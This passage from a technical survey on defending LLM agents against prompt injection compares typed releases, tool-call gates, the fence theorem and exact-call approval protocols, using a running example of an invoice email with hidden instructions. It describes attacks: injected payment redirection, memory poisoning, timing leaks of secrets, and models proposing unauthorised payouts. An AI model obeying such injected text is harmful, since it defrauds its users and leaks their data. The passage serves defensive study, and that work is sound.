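4. The trusted code mints a release for the `file_path` argument of this call.

The release records its type, the untrusted source it may draw on, its destination field, the code that created it, the validator that accepted it, and its provenance. CXI's formal definition also ties it to the value, the task run, the policy version and any constraints on the action. This comes close to the general check for a crossing, because the release specifies a value and a destination, comes from trusted code, and stops working when the policy changes, though it has no expiry time of its own.

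Santos-Grueiro calls the minting code a "declassifier", but the code doesn't reveal secrets, so in this report's terms a release is an endorsement.

An example with an approval shows why CXI excludes free text. Suppose an email from Acme says that the finance team has approved Acme's new account and gives the reference AP-203. Trusted code can look up AP-203 in the user's own approval records and, if the approval covers this user and this payment, mint a release for the approval field. The code can't look up the sentence about the finance team in the same way, so that sentence remains data. The agent may copy it into a payment note or a report but can't use it to satisfy the approval check. If another agent later reads the note and can act on it, CXI treats the sentence as untrusted again.

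The gate applies two tests to each protected field. Let $\Pi[f]$ be the set of everything that influenced field $f$, and $v_f$ the value in it. Leaving out the checks on the policy itself, the field passes only if

$$\big(\forall a \in \Pi[f]:\ \text{mayInfluence}(a,f)\big) \ \wedge\ \big(\exists a \in \Pi[f]:\ \text{authorizesValue}(a,v_f)\big).$$

Everything that influenced the field must have permission to do so, and at least one trusted source or release must authorise the actual value. The influence set includes whatever led the model to choose the value, even if its text came from somewhere else. A tool name copied from a trusted list still fails the check if the model picked it because of something in the build log.

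The gate therefore rejects a protected field if the model that wrote it has read the raw log, because the log is then in $\Pi[f]$. With a commercial model behind an API, CXI has one component read the log and extract typed facts, while the component that fills a field sees only trusted material and the releases valid for that field. When the operator runs the model directly, CXI can also block the model's attention, its mechanism for drawing on earlier text, from reaching untrusted tokens while it writes the field. The simplest version blocks the log but not the model's notes on it. A stricter version blocks both, though Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that it removes every trace of the log from the model's internal state.

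Some useful outputs can't be narrow. A coding agent has to produce a patch, and a patch that fixes the bug in an issue report will depend on that report. For such outputs, CXI works out the exact change the patch would make to a particular version of the repository, and a validator authorises that change. Changing the patch afterwards, or applying it to another version, invalidates the authorisation. This is a sensible extension, but it loses the main advantage of narrow values, because the validator has to judge code.

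### A valid format with the attacker's account

If the payment tool accepts a release of type `AccountNumber`, the choice of validator determines who gets paid. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes validators that check syntax, those that look something up in a trusted record, and those that limit the meaning or effect of a value.

A syntax validator might check that an account number has ten digits and a correct checksum. The attacker's account number passes, just as it satisfied the schema in CaMeL. Ten digits are too few to hold an instruction to forward invoices, but they can still identify any account at the bank, including the attacker's.

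A lookup validator compares the number with the user's supplier ledger, and this check, rather than the type, provides nearly all the protection here. If the ledger contains eight suppliers, the email can select only one of eight accounts, which cuts its influence from about 33 bits to 3. Redirecting the payment then helps the attacker only if one of those accounts is theirs.

When the user has named Acme, though, the agent can skip the comparison and take the number straight from the ledger. Releasing the payee is more useful when the user asks the agent to pay whoever has sent an invoice this week, because the choice of suppliers then has to come from the emails. The ledger can still limit that choice. The total usually has to come from the invoice, but a validator can use the ledger to refuse anything above the open purchase order.

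Santos-Grueiro tested format checks in 192 fixed cases. With no checks, untrusted text led to the use of a malicious tool every time. Requiring the correct output structure stopped all calls to the malicious tool, but in every case a call still ran with an untrusted value in a protected field, so a valid structure doesn't establish who chose the contents. With CXI this never happened, and the legitimate actions still went through. Any value without proper authority counted as a failure, even a harmless one, so the 100% failure rate for structured output doesn't mean that every call did damage.

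The models did not reliably respect these limits. In 300 adversarial trials, they proposed an unauthorised field value 196 times. A prompt that explained the field policy cut this to 67, still far too many for a payment system. In a separate test of 400 coding episodes, CXI's gate let no unauthorised action through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 produced output that CXI couldn't parse, 61 never received authorisation for their effects, and 35 ran an authorised action that didn't complete the task.

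The zero in the coding test means that the gate enforced its policies, but the test would have counted an action as authorised even if a weak validator had accepted the wrong file or account. Santos-Grueiro explicitly does not claim that the validators are complete. Writing the policies is also a lot of work. His policies covered 24 kinds of side effect and 149 fields, 85 of them protected. An audit initially found 18 problems, including releases with no stated destination and approval fields that accepted natural language.

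### Who controls the release

Type checks limit what a value looks like, but they don't limit who controls it. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced the requirement that an attacker should not be able to affect what secret information a system releases or whether it releases any.

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, develop the property for a small programming language. One of their examples is essentially this line, where `z` is secret and anyone can read `y`:

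```text
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change `x` decides whether the release happens, and one who can get a different secret copied into `z` decides what the program releases, even without being able to read `z`. If the attacker can do neither, the release is robust, and someone who interferes with the program learns no more than someone who only watches it. Robustness makes the program much easier to review, because a reviewer can check what it releases when nobody is attacking instead of imagining every possible attack.

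Suppose the user has told the agent to answer suppliers' routine questions, and the Acme email asks for a copy of purchase order 4417. A type check confirms that 4417 is a four-digit number. But by choosing the number, the sender chose which confidential document the agent would release, and the agent replies only because the sender asked. The release fails both parts of the property even though every value has the right type. The release would be robust if the user had asked for the reply and trusted code had selected the order from the user's own records.

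Giving only certain programs the right to declassify doesn't solve this, because an attacker can still influence those programs. Myers and colleagues point out that access control stops an attacker from declassifying information directly, while robustness also prevents this influence. Hardy's confused deputy is an example of the same weakness, since it had every permission it needed and its caller could still get it to misuse them.

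Costa and colleagues connect the property to FIDES. If a policy allows consequential calls only when everything that influenced them is trusted, but doesn't restrict who may receive the data, it provides a form of robust declassification. Any disclosure then happens in a trusted context, so one can assume it was intentional. Accepting an untrusted true/false answer as well removes part of this protection, because the email's author can influence whether the call happens.

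CXI authorises the call separately from its arguments. A release for `file_path` lets the log supply the path but doesn't permit the write. The write needs its own single-use capability for the same action, so the log can't cause a second write or an extra retry.

The property was designed for secrets, but the same two questions are useful for endorsement. Applying them strictly would rule out any account number taken from the email, because the sender controls it. Myers and colleagues also found full robustness too restrictive for many systems, so they added an explicit endorsement operation and a weaker guarantee, *qualified robustness*, which lets untrusted data have a limited effect on what a program releases. A typed release makes a similar exception. Its type limits how many values the sender can choose from, but excluding the sender's own account requires a check against something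 the sender doesn't control.

In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) considers a trusted validator that raises a value's trust after checking it, which he also calls declassification. The validator would have to run outside the language model and resist manipulation. To keep such exceptions small, he proposes treating each upgrade as an auditable capability, tied to specific values or transformations instead of granted globally. The idea comes from Macaroons, authorisation tokens that can carry conditions on their use. Chinaei proposes this as future work and has not built it.

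Tying the capability to a value would fix the weakness in Flume's $v^+$, which specifies only a tag. Tying it to a transformation is more convenient, because one capability could cover every number that passes the ledger comparison, but it is only as safe as that comparison. If Acme is a new supplier, the ledger has no entry to compare the number with, so someone who had confirmed the number with Acme separately would have to grant the capability.

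## Letting the text in and restricting what the agent may then do

Typed releases work when a developer can list in advance the facts an agent will need, which isn't possible for many requests. To sort out a disputed invoice, for example, the agent may have to read a long email thread, work out what Acme is objecting to, and use that to decide what to do next. A few typed answers couldn't hold all the information it needs.

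The alternative is to let the privileged model read anything and check its tool calls before they run. The attacker's words then enter the privileged prompt, but the harm, such as an unauthorized payment, happens when a tool runs. A tool call is much easier to check than an email because it consists of a tool's name and a few arguments, which ordinary code can compare with a policy.

A gate in this position can block a bad call regardless of why the model proposed it. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a hidden instruction and a backdoor planted in the model's weights can lead to the same attempt to change a payout account, and the same rule blocks both. The rule would also block the call if the model had made a mistake.

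Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, argue for keeping the decision outside the model. Two documents can contain the same words even though one comes from a colleague who is allowed to issue refunds and the other from an attacker who isn't. A deterministic defence that uses only the text and the user's request must treat them alike, so it either lets the attacker trigger a refund or blocks the colleague's. Telling them apart requires a record of who wrote each document, which the text can't reliably supply. They also argue that no system can generally rule out prompt injection while its model reads untrusted text, so the realistic goal is to limit what an injected instruction can do.

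### Checking the arguments of each call

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three widely used tools for building agents to see what happens between a model proposing a tool call and the tool running. LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right structure, and runs it. Developers can add a human approval step, but it is off by default. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services, lets developers limit the available actions and the access key's permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment reference the model supplies.

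All three therefore control which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a call is authorised with the specific values it contains. The audit covered specific versions of the public code, not any checks on Stripe's servers. Mellafe Zuvic describes the gap as a design choice that leaves the check to developers, not as a vulnerability. How much it matters in practice depends on how many developers add the check, which he didn't measure.

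His own gate, ScopeGate, applies five stages to every call:

1. *Scope.* The tool must appear in the operator's policy.
2. *Authorisation.* Each restricted argument, such as a payee's account, must be on the operator's list of permitted values.
3. *Money ceiling.* The amount must be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
4. *Idempotency.* Where the policy requires it, trusted code must supply a key that helps prevent the same action from running twice.
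5. *Default deny.* The call runs only if it passes every check, and any error counts as a refusal.

To test the gap, Mellafe Zuvic sent a call that changed a merchant's payout account through LangChain's normal code, with a simulated payment system behind it. The change went through, but ScopeGate refused the same call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, using tricks such as lookalike characters and malformed amounts. An AI attacker, given 40 turns and shown the reason for each refusal, then made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed. In a simulated payment agent, three models each proposed an unauthorised payout in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate refused all 30.

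Comparing a value with a list should stop every value that isn't on it, so these zeros mostly show that the code has few obvious bugs. Such bugs are worth testing for. An earlier prototype accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment amount because a simple comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it. There is much less evidence on whether ScopeGate lets legitimate work through. It refused none of ten harmless calls, but with so few trials the true refusal rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

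Such a gate is worth having because models can act on injected instructions. In a separate comparison, Mellafe Zuvic tested injected instructions that presented a dangerous action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it, but many high-volume services will use cheaper models.

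### Tying the call to today's request

A fixed list of permitted payees stays the same whatever the user wants today. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which the agent must get permission for each call. A policy engine issues a signed token that names the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, and a separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

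The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

- The agent isn't in a sandbox, where it has no authority.
- The tool is in the catalogue.
- Protected arguments come from acceptable sources.
- The policy allows the declared purpose.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds tokens for any required earlier steps.
- The new token wouldn't create a forbidden combination, such as one that pairs access to sensitive data with a way to send it out.

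The model sets the declared purpose itself, so a misled model can set it to "pay bill". The check on sources is more useful. The policy's author marks certain arguments as protected and decides which sources to trust, such as the user's request and selected application records. AgentCap refuses a protected argument if only untrusted content supports it. For example, an untrusted transaction record might contain an instruction to send money to an attacker. The payment may have a valid purpose, but AgentCap would refuse the attacker's account because it appears only in that record. A payee that appears in both the record and the user's request would pass.

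AgentCap is weaker than Context-to-Execution Integrity, which wouldn't let a model that has read the raw email fill in the payee at all. AgentCap lets the model fill it in if the value has trusted support, so hidden text can still influence which trusted value the model picks.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another collection of injection attacks, it cut the rates from 23.24% to 8.63% and from 11.95% to zero. When there were no attacks, task completion fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each result comes from a single run. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze the AgentDojo policies before testing, but they wrote them after reading the benchmark's tool and task descriptions, so the results show how well a careful policy works when its author knows the tasks in advance.

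The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o either aimed only to change the agent's written answer, used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or used values from fields that nobody had labelled untrusted. If GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, it had the same gaps, so its scores of zero are probably partly due to the model and not just the gate.

Each refusal multiplies the trust score by 0.7, and each normal call closes 1% of the remaining distance to 1. The score starts at 0.8 by default, which is also the minimum for sending money in the sample policy. One refusal lowers it to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal calls before it could pay anyone. An attacker who can't steal a payment might still be able to block payments by triggering a refusal.

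*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that turns the user's authenticated message into an *intent certificate*, a record of the kinds of action the user requested, the objects involved and the limits on each effect. The agent can use attachments, web pages, tool results and its own earlier answers to plan, but they can't add anything to the certificate. The certificate expires after a set time, and the design also allows it to expire after a number of turns or once the requested action is complete.

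Suppose the user asks for a summary of an attachment that contains the words "export all records". The certificate allows reading and summarising, so the gateway hides the export tool and refuses any call to it by name. The gateway also checks the contents of each call. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the gateway rejects a call to create one for 2350, even though the tool is permitted. In a small deterministic test with seven attack or ambiguous tasks, hiding tools alone allowed two unsafe actions, while checking call contents alone allowed none.

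Certificates can only narrow the permissions the organisation has already granted, so a wrong certificate can't add new ones. It can still be broader than the user's request, because a rule or a model has to interpret that request. In runs with real models, no unsafe action was completed, but the gateway accepted drafts that the request didn't justify in 9.09% to 27.27% of attack or mismatch tasks, depending on the run. A person would still have to catch those drafts. Zhu and Wang wrote all the tasks themselves, so the rates may not carry over to real requests.

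### Everyone who influenced the action

Conflux requires more than trusted support for a value. It asks whether every person whose information influenced an action has permission to perform that action. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt write $DC(e,a)$ for the set of people whose recorded information reached action $a$ during run $e$, and $P(u,a)$ for "person $u$ may perform $a$". The gate allows the action only if

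$$\forall u \in DC(e,a):\ P(u,a).$$

The permissions come from the organisation's existing access-control system. In one example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. Ben supplied the status, so the update needs his permission as well as Ava's. If an input's author is unknown, the gate blocks the action.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove, under five assumptions, that this rule prevents anyone from using the agent to exceed their own permissions. Every action must pass through the gate, the system must record everything that influenced each action, and the gate must apply the rule as written. The action that runs must match the one the gate checked, and the set of people who influenced it must be known and not empty.

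The complete record is the hardest to provide. Suppose an attacker controls a mail relay and holds back Acme's message withdrawing an invoice. The agent reads only the genuine invoice, so the record names Acme and omits the attacker, who caused the payment by holding back the withdrawal. Testing evidence is also limited, because the AgentDojo runs for Conflux only read data. They don't show whether the gate stops harmful actions or how much useful work it prevents.

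Each new author whose text the agent reads can only reduce what the agent may do, so the order of reading matters. If the user asks for two actions and only one depends on a stranger's document, the agent can perform the other action before opening the document.

### How early to take the tools away

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) works out exactly when an agent has to lose access to its tools. The proofs cover agents with a fixed plan, which is a list of steps chosen before the agent reads anything untrusted. The language model helps with some steps and may follow instructions in what it reads. A runtime monitor allows or refuses each tool call.

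Dongol compares this agent with a *reference agent* that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The agent is *relatively secure* if everything it leaks is something the reference agent could also leak. More precisely, for a run $tr$, let $\text{Sec}$ be the secrets in it, $\text{Act}$ the attacker's inputs and $\text{Obs}$ what the attacker sees. Two runs leak the difference between secrets $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ when

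$$\text{Sec}(tr_1)=\sigma_1,\quad \text{Sec}(tr_2)=\sigma_2,\quad \text{Act}(tr_1)=\text{Act}(tr_2),\quad \text{Obs}(tr_1)\neq\text{Obs}(tr_2).$$

Relative security requires that for every such pair, the reference agent has two runs that start from the same memory and trusted inputs and leak the same difference. The attacker may send the reference agent different emails.

This allows disclosures that the user intended. If Alice's agent sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an email that says "send your calendar" gains the attacker nothing, because a real meeting request would have produced the same reply. But if the agent also holds a password reset code and an email causes it to include the code in its reply, the agent fails, because no email makes the reference agent send it.

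The definition can be too permissive. Suppose the planned task lets an attacker learn whether one guess at a secret is right, and an injection makes the agent send the whole secret. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules this out by fixing the reference agent's inputs independently of the secrets.

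The main result concerns a *fence*, a rule that takes tools away when the agent reads untrusted content. The fence theorem shows that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- The fence removes every tool that an injected instruction could call, starting at the first untrusted read.
- Nothing gives those tools back later.
- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call. The call may contain any secret in the agent's memory.
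- The moments when the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance, so they don't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach it, but not their timing or any refused calls.
- The run ends. For endless runs, the theorem also needs the model not to go on obeying forever.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. Whenever the model attempts an injected call, the monitor silently blocks it while the reference agent waits. Both agents otherwise take the same steps, so the attacker sees the same messages from each. Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, verified the argument, so the main doubt is whether real agents meet the conditions. The comparison also covers only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between reads, so it can miss a secret that the agent reveals by whether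 it sends a message.

Dongol uses three versions of a plan to show why the agent must be restricted before it handles a secret. Each version includes a "lock" step that removes the tool for sending messages.

| Order of steps | What an injected message could contain |
| --- | --- |
| Read the email, read a secret, lock | The new secret or anything else in memory |
| Read the email, lock, read a secret | Anything already in memory |
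| Lock before reading the email | Nothing, because the agent can't send it |

The middle version can be unsafe even though the agent locks the tool before it reads the secret, because an agent often starts with private data from earlier work and the model can follow the email's instructions as soon as it has read them. The fence is essentially MITRE's low-water mark applied to tools, and it has the same drawback. An agent that must reply to an email after reading it can no longer do so. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the same tool, so even a monitor that refuses every call passes the test.

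An agent that handles one email after another needs its tools back at some point. Dongol shows that restoring them is safe at the start of a fresh session if the model keeps nothing from the earlier content. That condition failed in SpAIware, a reported attack on ChatGPT. A web page got the model to store an instruction in its long-term memory, and later conversations loaded it. In Dongol's model of the attack, the agent leaks because the fence treats the memory as trusted. Treating the memory as untrusted restores the guarantee.

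The one-call condition also matters because an injected instruction that can run a small program to change the agent's stored values can replace the text of a planned message with a secret. The planned call then sends the secret, and the fence doesn't stop it because the call itself wasn't injected. A sandbox that discards the program's changes prevents this, provided the fence also blocks the program's reads and calls.

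### Approving a tool or approving a call

User approval lets an agent act after it has read untrusted text. Dongol uses two examples to show that what the user approves makes a large difference. An agent repeatedly reads an email, asks Alice to approve a reply, and sends the reply. Its memory also holds private data, which the agent never sends under its plan.

In the first version, Alice's approval unlocks the sending tool for one message. The attacker's email contains the instruction "send the private data", and the model follows it just after Alice has approved her reply. The monitor lets the message through because the tool is permitted and the approval is fresh. The attacker receives the private data, and the monitor then refuses Alice's own reply because the injected call has used up the approval.

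In the other version, Alice approves the exact contents of the message. The monitor now allows the injected call only if the private data happens to be identical to her reply. Dongol compares the two possibilities:

| | Private data differs from the reply | Private data equals the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected call | Refused | Sent |
| Planned call, one step later | Sent | Refused, because the approval has been used |
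| What the attacker receives | Alice's reply | Alice's reply |
| When it arrives | At the planned step | One step early |

Someone who sees only the messages learns nothing about whether the private data matched Alice's reply, because one copy of the reply arrives either way. Dongol proves that this holds for any injected instruction that tries to send a message, as long as the model eventually stops following it. The agent sends all of Alice's approved replies and nothing else. Someone who also sees the timing can tell whether the data matched, which the reference agent never reveals.

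A chance match with Alice's reply would be rare, but Dongol's model allows an injected call to depend on anything in memory, and an attacker could exploit this. The email could tell the agent to copy Alice's approved reply if a chosen bit of the private data is 1, and to attempt some other message if it is 0. The timing of each reply would then reveal one bit, so 14 replies would be enough to reveal a four-digit PIN. A real model might not follow such an instruction reliably, and a system could probably hide the difference by sending approved messages only at fixed times. Even so, approving the exact call is clearly better than approving the tool, which gave the attacker everything in a single message.

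The definition in Dongol excludes two cases that matter a great deal for this approach. The first is *hijacking*, where an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything. The definition covers only leaks, and stealing a payment is usually hijacking, because the attacker wants money and may learn nothing. The second is an attack that works without the agent obeying any instruction. If the plan for the Acme invoice is to pay the account in the email, the reference agent pays the attacker as well, so extending the definition to payments wouldn't be enough to protect the invoice.

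The results also exclude agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. The fence theorem therefore doesn't apply to the agents that gain the most from letting the text in, since the main benefit is that an agent can decide what to do after reading it. The Conflux theorem does cover these agents, but only if the system can record everything that influenced each action.

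### Paying Acme after reading the email

Suppose the privileged model reads the whole invoice, including the hidden instruction to forward the last ten invoices. The table shows what each gate would do if the user already had Acme's account on file and the sender had no permission to act for the user. In this example, the ScopeGate and AgentCap policies restrict both payees and email recipients, AgentCap trusts the supplier ledger, and the fence covers payments and email.

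| Gate | Forward the last ten invoices to the attacker | Pay the attacker's account | Pay Acme's account on file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScopeGate | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| AgentCap | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Intent certificate | Refused | Held for confirmation | Held for confirmation |
| Fence | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Conflux | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The intent certificate blocks the forwarding because the user asked only for a payment. It can't determine which account should receive the payment, since the user's message names Acme but gives no account number. Zhu and Wang require a person to confirm a high-risk action before it runs. The fence and Conflux block even the correct payment once the agent has read the email.

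ScopeGate and AgentCap do best here, but the email can still influence the actions they allow. ScopeGate checks the account and the amount separately. If its list has eight suppliers and its ceiling is $10,000, a hidden instruction could turn a $480 payment to Acme into a $9,800 payment to any of the eight. AgentCap's sample banking policy protects only the recipient, not the amount. Checking the amount against the supplier's open purchase order, as with typed releases, would limit such changes.

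If Acme is a new supplier, someone still has to confirm its account number separately, as with handles and typed releases. But here the attacker's text has reached the model that talks to the user. It could make the agent report that Acme has changed banks and ask the user to approve the new account. The gate checks only tool calls, so it would not block that message.

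## Whether an approval covers exactly what crosses

When a person approves a new supplier's account number, the approval helps only if the agent then pays that account. Dongol showed with examples that approving the exact call protects far more than approving the tool. It takes some care to keep the executed call identical to the approved one, because the agent requesting approval may already be following an attacker's instructions.

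*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a European rule for online payments called *dynamic linking*. The code that authenticates a payment must apply to one amount and one payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. A code for a $480 payment to Acme can't be used to send $480 to anyone else or $4,800 to Acme. A code that covered the user's whole banking session would allow both.

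Kodathala and colleagues want the same rule for every consequential call an agent makes. An amount and a payee describe most of a payment, but an email has a body, attachments and perhaps several recipients, so an approval has to cover all the arguments. The approval also has to come from somewhere a compromised agent can't reach. They turn these two requirements into seven properties.

| Property | What it requires |
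| --- | --- |
| Agent independence | Nothing the agent controls can read, forge, answer, cover up or replay the approval |
| Effect binding | The call that runs has the same hash as the call the user approved, and the user's signature covers that hash |
| Freshness and single use | Each approval expires and causes at most one execution |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code builds everything the user sees from the real call, apart from one area labelled as the agent's explanation, and different calls look different |
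| Non-repudiation | Anyone with the user's public key can verify that the user's device signed that hash |
| Scope integrity | A reusable approval fixes every argument except those it explicitly frees within a limit, and it has a maximum number of uses and an expiry time |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't get an approval by sending a large number of requests |

The general check for a crossing already contains several of these, but here the hash covers the whole call, so one comparison checks both the account number and the field it goes into. Trusted rendering is new, because the general check does not cover what the approver saw. Under that check, a person could read one account number and validly approve another.

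### From a tool call to a signature

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) with all seven properties. It runs on a separate machine from the agent and holds the credentials for the tools. Suppose the agent proposes to pay $480 to the account in Acme's email:

1. The gateway rewrites the call in a *canonical* form, so that the same action always produces the same description. The description $\Delta$ includes the tool, the typed arguments, every recipient or account, the user, the session and an expiry time. If the tool has a declared format, the gateway refuses any argument that isn't in it.
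2. It computes the description's hash, $h = H(\text{JCS}(\Delta))$. JCS is a standard way of writing structured data so that equal data gives identical bytes, and $H$ is the hash function SHA-256.
3. A policy decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. If it has to ask, the gateway stores the description and gives the agent only an identifier for the request.
4. The user opens a page on their phone, which the gateway serves directly. Trusted code builds a card from $\Delta$ that shows the account and the amount. The agent's own explanation sits in a closed box marked as untrusted.
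5. The phone signs the approval with a *passkey*, a private key that stays with the user's device.
6. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
7. The agent comes back with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the call it stored in step 3. If the agent sends arguments again and their hash differs, nothing runs.

The phone doesn't sign $h$ alone. It signs a challenge

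$$c = H\big(\text{JCS}(\{\text{tag},\ h,\ \text{id},\ n,\ g\})\big),$$

where the tag names the protocol version, id identifies this request, $n$ is a number the gateway uses only once, and $g$ is the hash of a reusable permission if the user grants one. A signature for this payment therefore can't approve a second request, even for the same account and amount.

Step 7 is the best part of the design because ASU doesn't need the agent to submit the call again after the approval. Many systems let the agent resubmit it and then have to check that nothing has changed.

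If a design uses handles in place of values, the gateway has to substitute the values before it hashes and displays a call, or include their hashes in the description. If it hashes and displays `pay(to=$ACCOUNT, amount=$AMOUNT)`, the user has approved two variable names, and the payment will go to whatever `$ACCOUNT` contains when the call runs.

In the scripted tests of ASU, four attacks interfered with a call after the user had approved it. All four succeeded every time when the approval applied to the whole run or session, and none succeeded against ASU. ASU's result is nearly guaranteed by its design, as Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge, because an approval that names one call can't authorise a different one. The tests are still evidence that the code does what the design requires. The added delay is small, about 3.5 milliseconds for a call that needs approval and 3.4 to verify the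 passkey, not counting the network or the time the user takes to decide.

The phone itself made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no second device and no signature, gave the same result as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because ASU offered reusable permissions. But no experiment gave the attacker control of that computer's display, which is the main threat a separate phone protects against.

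### What the proofs cover

Kodathala and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that none exist within a model. The agent in the model is completely hostile. It chooses every call and every word of explanation, sees all the gateway's replies and all the signatures, and can send the gateway any message. The proofs hold for any number of sessions, but some of them depend on three assumptions:

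- *Attention.* The user decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- *Enrolment.* Only the owner of the device can register a user's first passkey.
- *Honest page.* The page on the phone displays the same call that it asks the phone to sign.

| What Tamarin proved | Which of the three it needs |
| --- | --- |
| A call runs only if the user approved that call beforehand | All three |
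| A call runs only if the user's device signed its hash | Enrolment |
| An approval causes at most one execution | None |
| A signature that a third party accepts came from the user's device and covers exactly that hash | Enrolment |
| A reusable permission covers only the approved tool and recipient, up to the approved amount | All three |

Removing any one of the assumptions let Tamarin find an attack. The honest-page assumption is perhaps the least obvious. A passkey device signs the challenge without displaying it, so the user has to trust the page. If the page is dishonest, the signature still proves which hash the device signed, but not that the user saw the corresponding call.

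Tamarin also showed that binding and single use are separate properties. A version of ASU that never marked approvals as used failed only the single-use proof. With an approval that named no particular call, the single-use proof succeeded but the binding proofs failed.

The model doesn't cover free text that a reusable permission allows to vary. Kodathala and colleagues also assumed in the model that different calls produce different cards, which they checked by testing the code. The proofs cover the protocol but not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it.

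### How agent software handles approvals today

The same paper includes an audit of ten *runtimes*, the software libraries developers use to build and run agents. Kodathala and colleagues wrote a test for each of nine runtimes and ran it with a stand-in for the language model, so the results don't depend on how any model behaves. They read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Some runtimes have two approval mechanisms, and one, smolagents, has none.

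| Property | Mechanisms measured | Passed | Partly passed | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect binding | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Freshness and single use | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Flood resistance | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Only the OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code-approval feature, and the Python library for the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to tools) bind an approval to the exact arguments. In the four runtimes that failed, the call that ran could differ from the one the user had approved. One of them still failed in its latest release, although an earlier report had listed only older versions as affected. The five partial results for single use all arise because the approval has no expiry or one-time number of its own and relies on the run's saved state.

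None of the seven mechanisms tested for flood resistance limited how many requests an agent could have waiting. Kodathala and colleagues concluded from reading the interfaces that no runtime produces a signed record of an approval that an outsider could verify. Most store the approval as an unsigned yes or no.

The audit tested the default behaviour of each runtime's documented approval step, and a careful developer could fix several of these problems. The audit left out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, which are proprietary. Even so, a developer who adds an approval step and assumes it covers the arguments will often be wrong.

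Other designers have already solved the problem of binding. AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments, rejected every attack on binding the study ran against it, although it enforces a total budget only if the developer's software tracks earlier payments. An approval design from Microsoft refused any call that had changed since it was approved. Most of the attacks that succeeded against the designs in the study exploited what the user saw.

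### Rendering what will really happen

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the combined requirement *Consent Integrity*. It has four conditions: a trusted program must build the description from the real action, the description must include everything relevant to security, the user must read and answer it over a channel the agent can't write to, and only the described action may run under that consent.

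The idea comes from digital signatures, where the rule is that what you see is what you sign. Hardware wallets for cryptocurrency follow it by sending the transaction details straight to a trusted screen. Weng identifies two reasons the rule is harder to follow for agents. The agent normally writes the description of the action, and the agent may be the attacker. Also, the action that a trusted program can observe may bear little resemblance to anything a person would recognise.

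A shell command that a coding agent asks to run is a harder case than a payment. The command could start a script, so its effect would depend on the script's contents, and the script could start a compiled program that nobody can readily inspect. Showing the user the exact command would fully satisfy effect binding but tell them very little about what the command would do.

No analyser can decode every action, so Weng requires only that the analyser label any action it can't classify as *uninspectable* and never present it as safe. His prototype keeps a list of trusted tools whose ordinary uses it allows without asking. He tested it on two public collections of commands that others had compiled.

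| Collection | Commands | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GTFOBins, ways to abuse standard Unix tools | 1,330 | 90.0% flagged, 10.0% passed without a question |
| tldr-pages, examples of normal use | 28,798 | 87.0% marked uninspectable, 4.1% passed without a question |

Every abuse that passed used a tool on the trusted list. Shortening the list would catch more of them, but most normal commands already trigger a warning just because their tool isn't on it. The prototype flagged 1,197 abuses, but it could name a specific danger in only 405 and marked the other 792 uninspectable. A user who approves one of those 792 commands approves its exact text without knowing what it does.

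The prototype covers only the analysis, the description and the binding. Weng assumes the other parts, namely that every action passes through the trusted program and that the agent can't interfere with the approval channel. So these figures measure how well the analyser describes commands, and the complete property is specified but not fully implemented.

### The same bytes, and only once

An approval can also fail to match the action that is executed when the approved call refers to something that can change. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this in a system where one component plans an action, another approves it, a third executes it and a fourth audits the record. The first version hashed the agent's stated intent, so an approval to run a particular file stayed valid even if the file's contents changed.

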